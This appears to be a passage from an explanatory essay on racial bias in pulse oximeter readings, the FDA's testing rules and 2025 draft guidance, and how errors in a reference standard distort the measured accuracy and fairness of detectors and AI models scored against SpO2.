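Little changed after these reports, partly because the evidence at the time was less one-sided than this list suggests. Some other early studies found no loss of accuracy in dark skin, though most had few Black patients. The 2005 error was also largest at saturations that few hospital patients reach. Near 90%, where doctors make many of their decisions about oxygen, good devices read only a point or two too high in dark skin. That sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't calculated how many extra missed cases it produces. Michael Sjoding, who led the 2020 study, told Malcom in *Racially Biased Oxygen Readings Could Be Putting Patients at Risk* that people at the time did not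 consider the 2005 findings significant enough to change practice.

Many doctors never saw the findings. *Black People Are Three Times More Likely to Experience Pulse Oximeter Errors* (Goold, Sjoding and Valley, 2021) states that medical schools did not routinely teach the findings and that nobody followed them up with thorough clinical studies. An intensive care physician responding to the 2020 study on the blog EMCrit admitted to having been vaguely aware of the bias but had assumed that only older oximeters had it. This was a reasonable guess, since nobody had published much to contradict it since 2007.

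### SpO2 as the working reference

Clinicians on the wards largely came to take SpO2 as true. *An essential medical device fails people of color* (Purtill, 2024) reports that doctors had traditionally treated the reading as one piece of evidence among many. Then COVID-19 filled the hospitals, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote SpO2 into its treatment guidelines. Staff were to start oxygen for any COVID-19 patient whose oximeter read below 90%. Above that, the decision was up to the doctor. With beds and oxygen tanks scarce, a reading of 92% could easily be enough for a doctor to withhold oxygen.

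Insurance rules had a similar effect before the pandemic. Noha Aboelata, the founder of a clinic in Oakland, California, told Purtill about a Black patient who seemed to need oxygen at home. Medicare would pay only if his saturation was below 90%, and his oximeter reading was too high. Aboelata didn't believe the reading and sent him to a hospital for an arterial blood test, which showed that he qualified. That test is the formal reference standard and had been available all along, but he got it only because his doctor distrusted the oximeter enough to send him for a painful procedure. Other patients told Aboelata that ambulance crews or emergency departments had sent them away because their readings were fine.

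This kind of trust also weakens the systems that are supposed to catch faulty devices. Hospitals, manufacturers and patients can report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. In slides from 2022, the FDA counted 635 reports about pulse oximeters, including 296 deaths, and only three mentioned skin pigmentation. Many of the reports lacked enough information to tell whether the reading had been wrong. People can't report a falsely high reading until they discover that it was false, which usually takes a blood test, and they won't connect the error with skin tone unless they know that skin tone can affect the reading.

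### Blood tests that nobody had compared by race

Clinicians constantly drew arterial blood in intensive care, so the reference-standard explanation is wrong. Sjoding's team needed no new patients for the 2020 study because the two sets of records already held about 48,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood tests. The larger set had been available to researchers free of charge since 2018. Another study, described in NEJM Clinician, found more than 128,000 pairs from over 26,000 patients in the records of three US academic centers.

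A doctor could hardly have seen the bias in one patient's results. Suppose an oximeter shows 94% and the blood test shows 88%. Cold hands, a trembling finger, nail polish or a badly placed clip could explain the difference, and the doctor would treat the patient according to the blood test. The bias shows up only when someone collects many such pairs, sorts them by race or skin tone, and checks whether the oximeter tends to read too high in some groups. Hospitals recorded race but rarely skin tone, and they had no routine reason to make this comparison.

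The stored pairs of oximeter and arterial readings were also a skewed sample. *How Accurate is Pulse Oximetry in the ICU?*, a commentary on an earlier accuracy study, describes when staff draw arterial blood in its writer's intensive care units. Every ventilated patient has a routine test before morning rounds and another whenever staff change the ventilator settings. Staff usually draw an extra sample if SpO2 falls below a set value, typically 90%. They are therefore more likely to test, and so catch the error, when the oximeter reads falsely low than when it reads falsely high.

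Drawing blood only when the oximeter reads low can hide much of the error. Suppose 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients all have a true saturation of 88%. The oximeter's average error is zero in light skin and +2 points in dark skin, with random error of 2 points (one standard deviation) in both groups. If staff draw blood only when the oximeter reads below 90%, they test about 84 of the light-skinned patients and 50 of the dark-skinned ones. Among those tested, the average error is −0.6 points in light skin and +0.4 in dark skin, so the gap in the records is about 1 point instead of the real 2. Worse, the records contain no occult hypoxemia, because nobody with an acceptable reading had a blood test.

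Routine morning tests of arterial blood made Sjoding's study possible. Staff do these tests whatever the oximeter shows, so the results include some patients whose readings look fine. Ordinary wards rarely do routine arterial tests, so there is much less data from them.

Trust in the oximeter reduced the number of blood tests, especially for patients whose readings were falsely high, which left fewer comparisons that could expose the error. Clinicians still ordered some tests, though, and a few days' work on existing records would probably have revealed the error years earlier.

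### How the Michigan team came to look

Purtill describes how Sjoding's team began with patients in the spring of 2020 who were short of breath, were confused or had an irregular heartbeat despite SpO2 readings of 92% or higher. Many of the critically ill COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan were Black, and arterial blood tests kept showing lower oxygen levels than the oximeter. The team first suspected that the virus somehow made low oxygen harder to detect, which was a sensible guess because the disease was new and the oximeter was already well established.

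The idea that the fault lay with the device came from Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She began reading about the oximeter's history after watching one at night while her husband was ill with COVID-19. She found the 1990 and 2005 papers and wrote about them in "How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias", which Boston Review published in August 2020. Sjoding, who read the article, was a lung specialist working in intensive care, but he told Purtill, "I didn't know this whole literature."

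In a later letter to readers, Boston Review says that the essay "changed the world". The letter is also an appeal for donations, so some exaggeration is likely, but the link between the essay and the study by Sjoding's team is well supported. Sjoding describes the same link, and the essay is the first reference in his team's paper. The team then searched the hospital's records and published in December, about four months after the essay.

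The discovery required three things: patients who looked sicker than their readings suggested, blood tests that confirmed they were, and an old explanation that the team used to decide how to sort the data. The blood tests had been in hospital records for years, but they were not enough on their own. It's hard to say how much longer the error would have gone without attention if the pandemic had not put so many Black patients in intensive care at once, or if Moran-Thomas had not written about the subject.

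### Calibration, trade secrets and an older ear oximeter

The delay in *fixing* oximeters has other causes. In 1990 Jubran and Tobin suggested that the error came from calibrating mostly on White volunteers, and they recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and improve the calibration. They wrote 31 years later that they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to build an adjusted algorithm into its devices. This may be too harsh, since Masimo reports a more balanced calibration. In 2026 Medtronic, which makes Nellcor oximeters, announced that the FDA had cleared a new processor it designed to read more consistently across skin tones.

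Tobin and Jubran also point out that the algorithms are trade secrets. A hospital cannot see the calibration curve in its oximeters, find out who supplied the data for it, or tell how far off it might be for a particular patient. Meir Kryger, a sleep specialist at Yale, told Parkins in *A choppy history of racial bias in oximetry* that he had asked manufacturers for their validation data and couldn't get it. Secrecy explains only part of the error's persistence, because anyone with a laboratory can buy an oximeter, draw arterial blood and measure the error, as Bickler's team did. It mainly stopped outsiders from correcting the curve once they knew it was wrong.

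In the 1970s Hewlett-Packard made an ear oximeter that used eight wavelengths of light instead of the usual two. Kryger remembers it as his "gold standard". According to Parkins, the company included 248 Black volunteers when it calibrated the device, and users could also calibrate it with the blood of the person they were about to test. Hewlett-Packard left the oximeter business in the 1980s, as smaller two-wavelength devices took over.

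The 1991 exercise study complicates the usual account that engineers had solved the problem and the industry then forgot the solution. The study's second device, a Hewlett-Packard ear oximeter, read only 0.4 points too low at simulated sea level but 4.8 points too low at a simulated 4,000 meters. The researchers concluded that, at low saturations, an error earlier work had found in White people was larger in Black people. They tested no White men themselves, so the comparison is loose. Still, at simulated high altitude, the Hewlett-Packard device's error was about half the Biox's and ran in the safer direction, toward false alarms. The device shows that a manufacturer could take skin tone seriously in the 1970s, though perhaps not that it had removed the error.

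Phil Bickler, who led the 2005 study, blamed "inertia and denial in the industry" in an interview with Purtill. Manufacturers had little reason to hurry because their devices met the FDA's accuracy recommendation, few buyers asked about skin tone, and publishing separate results for dark skin would have revealed a flaw that competitors could keep quiet about in their own devices.

### Approval by one pooled figure

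In guidance last updated in 2013, the FDA advised manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least 10 healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". The standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which many other countries rely on, also set a minimum of 10 people. Neither required a separate accuracy figure for people with dark skin. A device passed if its A_RMS across everyone tested was no more than 3 points under the FDA guidance or 4 under the ISO standard.

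Pooling leaves room for a very large error in a small group. Take a device that has no average error in light skin and random error of 2 points in everyone. If 15% of the measurements come from dark-skinned volunteers, the device could read an average of 5.7 points too high in those volunteers and still have a pooled A_RMS just under 3:

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × (5.7² + 2²)) ≈ 2.98

FDA reviewers could in principle have noticed from the detailed data that a device was less accurate on dark skin. But with only two dark-skinned volunteers, they could not have told whether the errors came from skin tone or from something unusual about those two people's fingers.

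The phrase "darkly pigmented" was also open to interpretation. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports tests on 34 healthy people whose skin color the researchers judged by eye and measured with a spectrophotometer. People judged dark by eye often did not measure as dark. A manufacturer could therefore have followed the advice without testing anyone with very dark skin. Nine of the 11 devices performed worse in the darkest group than in the lightest.

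Many manufacturers may not have followed even this advice, which was not binding. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the 2013 advice. A company might have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, so the share that tested them is probably higher than 25%, but readers of the other summaries cannot tell.

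Most oximeters reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix for Pulse Oximeters* argues that this process carried the bias of 1980s devices into current ones. The older oximeter in effect becomes another reference, so a new device with the same error looks equivalent. But manufacturers also had to compare their devices' readings with arterial blood measurements, so the process could have caught the error if the FDA had asked for enough dark-skinned volunteers and a separate result for them.

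### The 2025 draft rules

The FDA warned the public about skin pigmentation and other sources of error in February 2021, two months after Sjoding's paper. It published new draft guidance almost four years later, in January 2025, after two meetings of outside advisers and a missed deadline. In the draft, the FDA recommends testing at least 150 healthy people and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Testers would sort the volunteers into three groups using the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, with at least a quarter in each group. They would also measure skin color with an instrument, including at the spot where the sensor sits.

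The draft would still require a pooled A_RMS below 3, but it adds limits on how much the error can vary with skin tone. The average errors for any two skin-tone groups should differ by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is from 70% to 85%. A similar limit applies to skin color as measured by the instrument. Manufacturers would have to show with statistical confidence that their device meets each limit.

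This is a big improvement on two volunteers, but EXAKT showed that differences of 1.5 points or less can multiply the number of missed cases. The volunteers would still be healthy people in a laboratory, with better circulation than many patients. The draft also leaves out oximeters that companies sell as general wellness, sports or aviation products. These don't need FDA clearance, but people buy them in shops and online for much the same purpose. Undark (2025) reports that home users are the fastest-growing part of the market.

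*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) examines how much difference stricter rules would make to devices already in use. It reports tests of 34 oximeters in healthy adults, in groups of at least 24 people with at least a quarter of them dark-skinned. The researchers applied both the existing rules and the stricter ones they expected, based on what the FDA and ISO had shared when the study was designed.

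| Rule | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO 2017 (A_RMS of 4 or less) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (A_RMS of 3 or less) | 22 |
| Expected ISO rule, with a limit on skin-tone differences | 21 |
| Expected FDA rule, with a limit on skin-tone differences | 1 |

Although 33 of the 34 devices failed the expected FDA rule, only 11 read higher in dark skin than in light. iccn, in *We have been auditing the wrong layer*, reports a median difference of 1.42 points for those 11 and dates the journal version of the study, in *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, to April 2026. The small groups probably explain many of the failures. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for reasons unrelated to skin. With six people in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 1.7 points either way. Even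 a device with no skin-tone error would then usually fail to show that the difference is below 1.5 points. With 38 people in each group, as in a study of 150, the interval extends only about 0.7 points either way. More devices passed when the researchers used larger groups.

The researchers also simulated choosing different sets of volunteers, and 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the set. Even if every blood test were perfectly accurate, the result would still partly depend on which volunteers were tested. A device that narrowly failed might well pass if the company retested it, unchanged, on new volunteers.

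Some of the specialists who pressed for new rules have related concerns about the draft. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes an article in which Michael Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended harm if the FDA doesn't refine it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA put the final guidance on its second-tier list for the coming year. That list covers documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. The 2013 advice, which sets a minimum of two dark-skinned volunteers, remains in effect until the FDA publishes the final guidance.

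## How a wrong reference changes the score of whatever is tested against it

Under the FDA's rules, oximeters are checked against arterial blood, but on a ward the oximeter's reading (SpO2) is often the reference for judging something else, such as a new monitoring program. Errors in the reading then change the program's score, and simple counting shows by how much and in which direction.

### One perfect detector and two groups of patients

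Suppose a detector gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a patient is hypoxemic, meaning that SaO2 is dangerously low. *Prevalence* is the share of patients who truly are hypoxemic. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of those patients that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of all other patients that it does not flag. The false alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The reference also gives a yes or no for each patient, so it too has a sensitivity and specificity. A tester who takes the reference as true can only count how often the detector agrees with it, which gives the detector's *apparent* sensitivity and specificity.

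Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 (20%) are truly hypoxemic. The reference misses 10% of the hypoxemic patients in A and 30% in B, and it produces no false positives. In A, it labels 180 patients as hypoxemic and 820 as not hypoxemic, but 20 of those 820 are hypoxemic. In B, it labels 140 as hypoxemic and 860 as not hypoxemic, but 60 of those 860 are hypoxemic.

A perfect detector flags the 200 hypoxemic patients in each group and nobody else. In A, 180 of its alarms match the reference, and the tester counts the other 20 as false alarms. The reference labels 820 patients in A as not hypoxemic, so the false-alarm rate is 2.4%. In B, the tester counts 60 false alarms among 860 such patients, or 7.0%. The detector's accuracy appears to be 98% in A and 94% in B. A reader would conclude that the detector makes mistakes and that its false-alarm rate is nearly three times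 as high in B.

A detector that copies the reference scores 100% in both groups, even though it misses 10% of cases in A and 30% in B. Against the same reference, the perfect detector looks inaccurate and unfair. The table also includes an ordinary detector that, in both groups, catches 80% of cases and raises false alarms for 5% of other patients.

| Detector | True accuracy (A, B) | Score against the reference (A, B) | Apparent false alarm rate (A, B) |
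|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 98%, 94% | 2.4%, 7.0% |
| Copy of the reference | 98%, 94% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Ordinary | 92%, 92% | 90.8%, 88.4% | 6.8%, 10.2% |

Some real references behave like this one. Laboratories traditionally diagnose infection with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, by growing the bacteria from a sample. This method, called culture, almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* compares culture and four other tests on 623 patient samples, using a statistical model that allows for the missed infections. Under this model, two of the other tests had a sensitivity and specificity above 97%. All four looked worse than they were when measured against culture alone, partly because detecting an infection that culture had missed counted as a false positive.

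### The formulas for apparent accuracy

The general formulas assume that the detector and the reference make their errors independently, given the patient's true state. Among truly hypoxemic patients, for instance, the detector must be no more likely to miss the ones that the reference also missed. Write p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR for the reference's. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives formulas equivalent to these:

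apparent sensitivity = [p·SeR·Se + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)(1 − Sp)] / [p·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [p(1 − SeR)(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·SpR·Sp] / [p(1 − SeR) + (1 − p)·SpR]

The denominator of the first formula is the share of patients the reference labels as hypoxemic, rightly or wrongly, and the numerator is the share the detector flags as well. If the detector and the reference make independent errors, apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of the rate at which the detector flags patients who are hypoxemic and the rate at which it flags patients who aren't. Any useful detector flags hypoxemic patients more often, so wrong labels can only lower the average. The same is true of specificity, so a faulty reference makes a useful detector look worse than it is, or at best no different.

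How much worse the score gets depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 patients are hypoxemic, and the reference labels all of them correctly but also labels 1% of the others as hypoxemic. It then labels 199 patients as hypoxemic, 99 of them wrongly. A perfect detector flags only the 100 real cases, so its sensitivity appears to be about 50%, even though 99% of the reference labels are right. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* also finds that even small errors in a reference can badly distort the results.

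If the reference's error rates are known, the formulas can also be used in reverse to correct a test's apparent scores. Sherwin gives an invented study of 110 patients in which a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. With a reference known to be 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. With a reference that is 75% sensitive and 90% specific, Sherwin gives the corrected specificity as 100%, but the formula yields 101.5%. An impossible result means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, that the errors are not independent, or that chance has distorted a small sample. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists three such correction methods. All three need independent errors and known error rates for the reference, and those rates are often the hardest thing to find out.

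### Points lost and points gained

Most AI evaluations report a single accuracy score, and for that there is a simpler formula. When a label is wrong, a system that gives the right answer loses a point it deserved. A system that gives the same wrong answer as the label gains a point it didn't deserve. A different wrong answer scores nothing, as it should. Let a be the system's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. On the items with wrong labels, let r be the share the system gets right and m the share on which it matches the label. Then

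score = a − e·r + e·m

For the perfect detector in group B, a and r are 1 and m is 0, so the score is 1 − 0.06, or 94%. For the copy, a is 0.94, r is 0 and m is 1, so the score is 0.94 + 0.06, or 100%. Random, differential and shared errors affect scores differently because they lead to different values of e, r and m.

### Random label errors

If label errors are random, the system is as accurate on the wrongly labeled items as on the rest, so r equals a. With yes-or-no labels, it matches a wrong label whenever its own answer is wrong, so m equals 1 − a. When 10% of labels are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 92% scores 83.6%, and one with 90% scores 82.0%. Both scores fall by about 8 points, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.6.

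Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the expected gap between two models' scores is (2q − 1) times the true gap, where q is the share of labels that are right. As long as more than half of the labels are right, the better model stays ahead on average. It can still score lower by chance, and random label errors make that more likely. On a 500-question test where the two models also err independently of each other, the chance that the worse one scores higher rises from about one in eight to about one in six.

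With 10% of labels wrong, a test needs about 56% more items to separate two models as reliably as a test with perfect labels. Evaluation developers often pay several people to label each item and take the majority vote, but Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label each for more items is better. Their result applies to comparing two yes-or-no classifiers when labels don't favor the worse one, and doesn't cover measuring how accurate either classifier is.

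Rankings have also stayed the same despite real label errors, which are unlikely to be purely random. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that removing or correcting the wrong labels in the image tests ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change how the models ranked. Despite the paper's title, the result is fairly reassuring for those two tests.

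### Differential errors

More data doesn't correct a comparison between groups when label errors are more common in one group than in the other. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, call this label bias, to distinguish it from label noise. In the oximeter example, 2% of the labels are wrong in group A and 6% in group B. Suppose the perfect detector now raises 30 false alarms in A but remains perfect in B. Its true accuracy is 97% in A and 100% in B, but it scores 95% in A and 94% in B, so it appears more accurate in the group where it is actually less accurate.

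Trying to fix the apparent unfairness can harm patients. Suppose developers must lower the original perfect detector's apparent false alarm rate in B to the 2.4% it shows in A. It can then keep only 21 of its 60 apparent false alarms there. All 60 of those patients are in fact hypoxemic, so the adjusted detector misses at least 39 people whom the original caught.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that equal error rates measured on noisy labels imply equal true sensitivity if the labels are equally noisy in every group. When the noise differs between groups, a classifier can satisfy the fairness test and still be unfair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions where people who are turned down never get a true label, so a predictor fills in the missing ones. An algorithm tuned on these labels may shrink the measured gap between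 groups without narrowing the real one. The paper gives conditions that would keep the real gap within a chosen limit. One is that the measured gap stays below half that limit, but the conditions also depend on the predictor's errors for the people who were turned down, which nobody can observe.

Differential errors can also exaggerate a real gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumors on MRI scans. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The model scored 0.040 lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest when expert radiologists had drawn the reference outlines. The gap was 0.056, or 40% larger, when the reference outlines came from another program that was less accurate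 for younger patients.

A case from criminal justice has the same one-sided errors as the oximeter example. Journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, against records of new arrests. They found that it gave Black defendants more false positives and fewer false negatives than White defendants. But some people reoffend without being arrested, and the records count them as not having reoffended. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examine what happens if police miss a larger share of White reoffenders than of Black ones. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat the records of Black defendants as correct.

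At most one of the two measured disparities in COMPAS's error rates can be larger than the true disparity. For White defendants, the measured false positive rate was 23% and the measured false negative rate was 48%. The true gap in false positives can be smaller than the measured one only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden White reoffenders as high risk. The true gap in false negatives can be smaller only if it rated fewer than 48% of them as low risk. These conditions can't both hold, because the two shares must add up to 100%. Fogliato and colleagues show this without knowing who the hidden reoffenders are, but they can't tell from the data alone which gap, if either, is overstated.

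Label errors can also affect one model more than another. Two models' scores differ only because of items on which they disagree. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 items, the better model alone is right on 60 and the worse one alone on 40, a true gap of 2 percentage points. If 90% of the labels are right in both batches, and each wrong label credits the model that was wrong, the measured gap is 1.6 points. But if only 65% are right in the batch of 60, the better model is credited with 39 of those items and the worse one with 21. In the batch of 40, where 90% are still right, the worse model is credited with 36 and the better one with 4. The worse model now leads by 14 items, or 1.4 points. The ranking flips once fewer than about 77% of the labels in the batch of 60 are right.

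Dorner and Hardt state this condition in general form and assume that it rarely causes trouble, because the items the better model gets wrong are probably harder for human labelers too. That assumption seems weaker for a model that knows more than the people who wrote the labels, because the questions that only this model answers correctly may be the ones the label writers got wrong.

### Shared errors

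A system gains points from wrong labels when it makes the same mistakes as the reference. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, used the same measure of overlap to score one model's outlines of the neck bones and discs on 76 MRI scans. The outlines averaged 0.897 against expert outlines. The same outlines scored 0.973 against those of a second model that had learned from some of the same expert labels. The two models' outlines resembled each other more than either set resembled the experts', so the second score mostly measured the similarity between the models.

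Changing the reference also changed the result of a fairness audit. The number of statistical tests showing a significant difference between patient groups rose from 0 of 63 with the expert outlines to 11 with the machine outlines, all of them for age. The gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 0.027 to 0.006, but scores within each group varied only a quarter as much, so a trivial gap became statistically significant. Juni and colleagues had to reconstruct the machine reference because the dataset's original labeling model was unavailable, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the reference because nothing else changed.

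Sharing even some of the reference's errors can raise a test's score a lot. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with 20% prevalence, as in groups A and B, and a reference that catches half of all cases and never raises a false alarm. A new test that truly catches 80% of cases appears to catch 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

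Shared errors don't always inflate every measure, though. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) considers a test and a reference that each have 80% sensitivity and specificity and a moderate tendency to err on the same patients. The test's sensitivity looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, for example, apparent sensitivity is 63% at 10% prevalence and 87% at 90% prevalence. With yes-or-no labels, a system's overall accuracy looks too high if it repeats more than half of the reference's errors and too low if it repeats fewer than half.

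Shared errors can reverse a ranking. In group B, a detector that copies all of the reference's mistakes and makes its own on another 5% of patients has a true accuracy of 89%, but it scores 95%, while a perfect detector scores 94%. A worse system can overtake a better one if the true gap between them is less than twice the reference's error rate, which is 12 points here. If both systems repeat the reference's mistakes equally often, the effect cancels out. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which the measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

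A reference and the system tested against it are especially likely to share errors when they rely on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In some studies, the labels come from experts reading the same X-ray that the model sees, so neither can find disease that the X-ray doesn't show. A separate 3D scan would be an independent reference, though it catches only 89–91% of the disease that tissue samples reveal. Labels from the same X-ray are acceptable if the claim is only that the model finds what experts see in the image.

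The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that manufacturers report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity when they compare a new test with something other than a reference standard. The calculation is the same, but "sensitivity" would imply that the other test was right. The guidance also notes that two tests can agree well even when both perform poorly.

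### The score ceiling

If a fraction e of the labels in an answer key is wrong, a system that is always right scores 1 − e. With 6% of the labels wrong, it scores 94%. A system can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. One that scores 97% must have matched wrong labels on at least 3% of the items, which is half of the errors in the key.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, but it has several possible causes. The model may have seen the answer key during training, learned from the same faulty source as the people who wrote the key, or misread a badly worded question in the same way they did. On multiple-choice questions, it may also have matched a few wrong labels by luck. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out these problems, because a model can match many wrong labels and still lose points through other mistakes.

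People sometimes use a lower ceiling, the rate at which human labelers agree with each other. Suppose two people label yes-or-no items, and each is right 90% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of items, but a system that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated pairs of noisy labelers and trained a simple model on their labels. On a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.67 with the labelers, and the labelers averaged 0.58 with each other, because the model had averaged out some of their random mistakes. This advantage can disappear when the labelers use information that the model doesn't have.

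The 1 − e rule depends on each item having one right answer. A test might have 100 questions, 20 of which have two acceptable answers, and a key that records only one answer for each. No label is wrong, so the rule gives a ceiling of 100%. But a system that always answers acceptably, and picks at random when there are two acceptable answers, will score about 90%. Another system might score 98% because it has learned the key writer's preferences, without sharing any mistakes with the key.

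Wrong labels lower the highest score a correct system can get only when they reject right answers. Test suites for code can be wrong in the other direction, by being too loose and accepting bad repairs. If those are the only faulty suites, a program that always writes good repairs still scores 100%.

Evaluators also have to estimate e, usually by checking a sample of the labels. If they check 100 labels at random and find 6 wrong, the true value of e could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. The ceiling is then between 87% and 98%, so a model that scores 96% may or may not be above it.

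## AI systems trained and graded on oximeter readings

Some AI systems learn from oximeter readings and are then tested against them, so an error in SpO2 affects both what they learn and how they score.

### Forecasting low oxygen during surgery

In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on records of 57,173 operations to warn of low oxygen during surgery. At each moment, the network received the patient's last 60 oximeter readings, one per minute, and estimated the risk of hypoxemia in the next five minutes. The label also came from the oximeter, because the researchers defined hypoxemia as an SpO2 of 92% or lower.

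They then compared it with anesthesiologists on 523 moments from other operations. The doctors saw everything the operating room had recorded, including other vital signs and drug doses, but they worked at a computer and couldn't examine the patient. The score was the *AUROC*, the chance that a random moment followed by hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than a random moment that isn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.731 and the doctors 0.659.

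This is good evidence that the network was better at predicting the oximeter's readings. It doesn't establish that the network was better at predicting low blood oxygen, because the study used no arterial blood tests and gave no results by race or skin tone. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high in a patient whose SaO2 falls to 90%. It shows 93%, so the label is "no hypoxemia". A doctor who predicted the drop from other signs is scored as raising a false alarm, while a network that predicted a reading of 93% is scored as correct. Unlike the network, the doctors had other information that could have revealed the error, but they may have relied mostly on the oximeter too, in which case the wrong labels would have affected both scores about equally.

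The same error would shorten the warning. If this patient's saturation is falling by a point a minute, the true value reaches 92% three minutes before the display shows it. A perfect forecast of the display five minutes ahead would therefore give only two minutes' warning of the true drop to 92%.

Erion and colleagues proposed adding their network to the $250 oximeters that nonprofits distribute in poorer countries, where staff may have no other monitor to check the reading against. They cite a study from Uganda in which 96% of anesthesia providers were not physicians. An imperfect warning could still be much better than none, but the 523 test moments give little evidence of how well the network would work for patients there, most of whom have dark skin.

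### Estimating oxygen from breathing

He, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer*, built a system that estimates a sleeping person's blood oxygen without touching them. A device in the bedroom sends out weak radio waves, software infers the person's breathing from the reflections, and a neural network uses the breathing to estimate oxygen every second. The researchers trained the network on data from three sleep studies in which people wore a breathing belt and a pulse oximeter overnight. In a test of the radio version on 32 people, its estimates differed from the oximeter's by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

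He and colleagues also found that the oximeter labels were higher on average in Black subjects than in White subjects, while the network's predictions for the two groups were closer together. They concluded that the network had corrected or reduced the oximeter's bias.

That is plausible because the network had no information about race or skin tone. Its inputs were breathing and sex, and it also estimated the sleep stage. If breathing doesn't reveal skin tone, the network can't learn to overestimate oxygen saturation only for Black subjects, so it can only spread the error over everyone. For example, if labels were one point too high for one-fifth of the subjects, its predictions would be about 0.2 points too high for all of them. The researchers mention race as a possible extra input, but adding it could have taught the network to reproduce the bias.

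But the smaller gap could also mean that the network failed to learn a real difference. A network that output 96% for everybody would show no racial gap. This network was much more accurate than that, but its typical error was still larger than the one-point bias it was supposed to have corrected. Its correlation with the labels was only about 0.5, and because the researchers calculated it within four-minute stretches, it mainly measures how well the network tracked changes in one person's oxygen level, and is little help in judging differences between people. Black and White subjects could also have differed in their true oxygen levels, since the researchers pooled three studies with different participants, one of which included only men.

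The table gives invented averages for both explanations.

| | Black subjects | White subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Oximeter label | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Network's prediction | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| SaO2, if the network is less biased than its label | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| SaO2, if the network missed a real difference | 96.0% | 95.0% |

The labels and predictions are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart would take other evidence, such as arterial blood samples taken overnight from Black and White sleepers. If the oximeter read higher relative to the blood test in Black sleepers and the network didn't, the network would be less biased than the oximeter. If the blood tests showed the same gap as the oximeter, the network would have missed a real difference. It is also possible that part of the gap is real and part is oximeter error.

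The usual laboratory test for oximeters wouldn't work well here, because changing the gas that volunteers breathe disrupts the normal link between breathing and saturation that the network depends on.

### Devices tested against another oximeter

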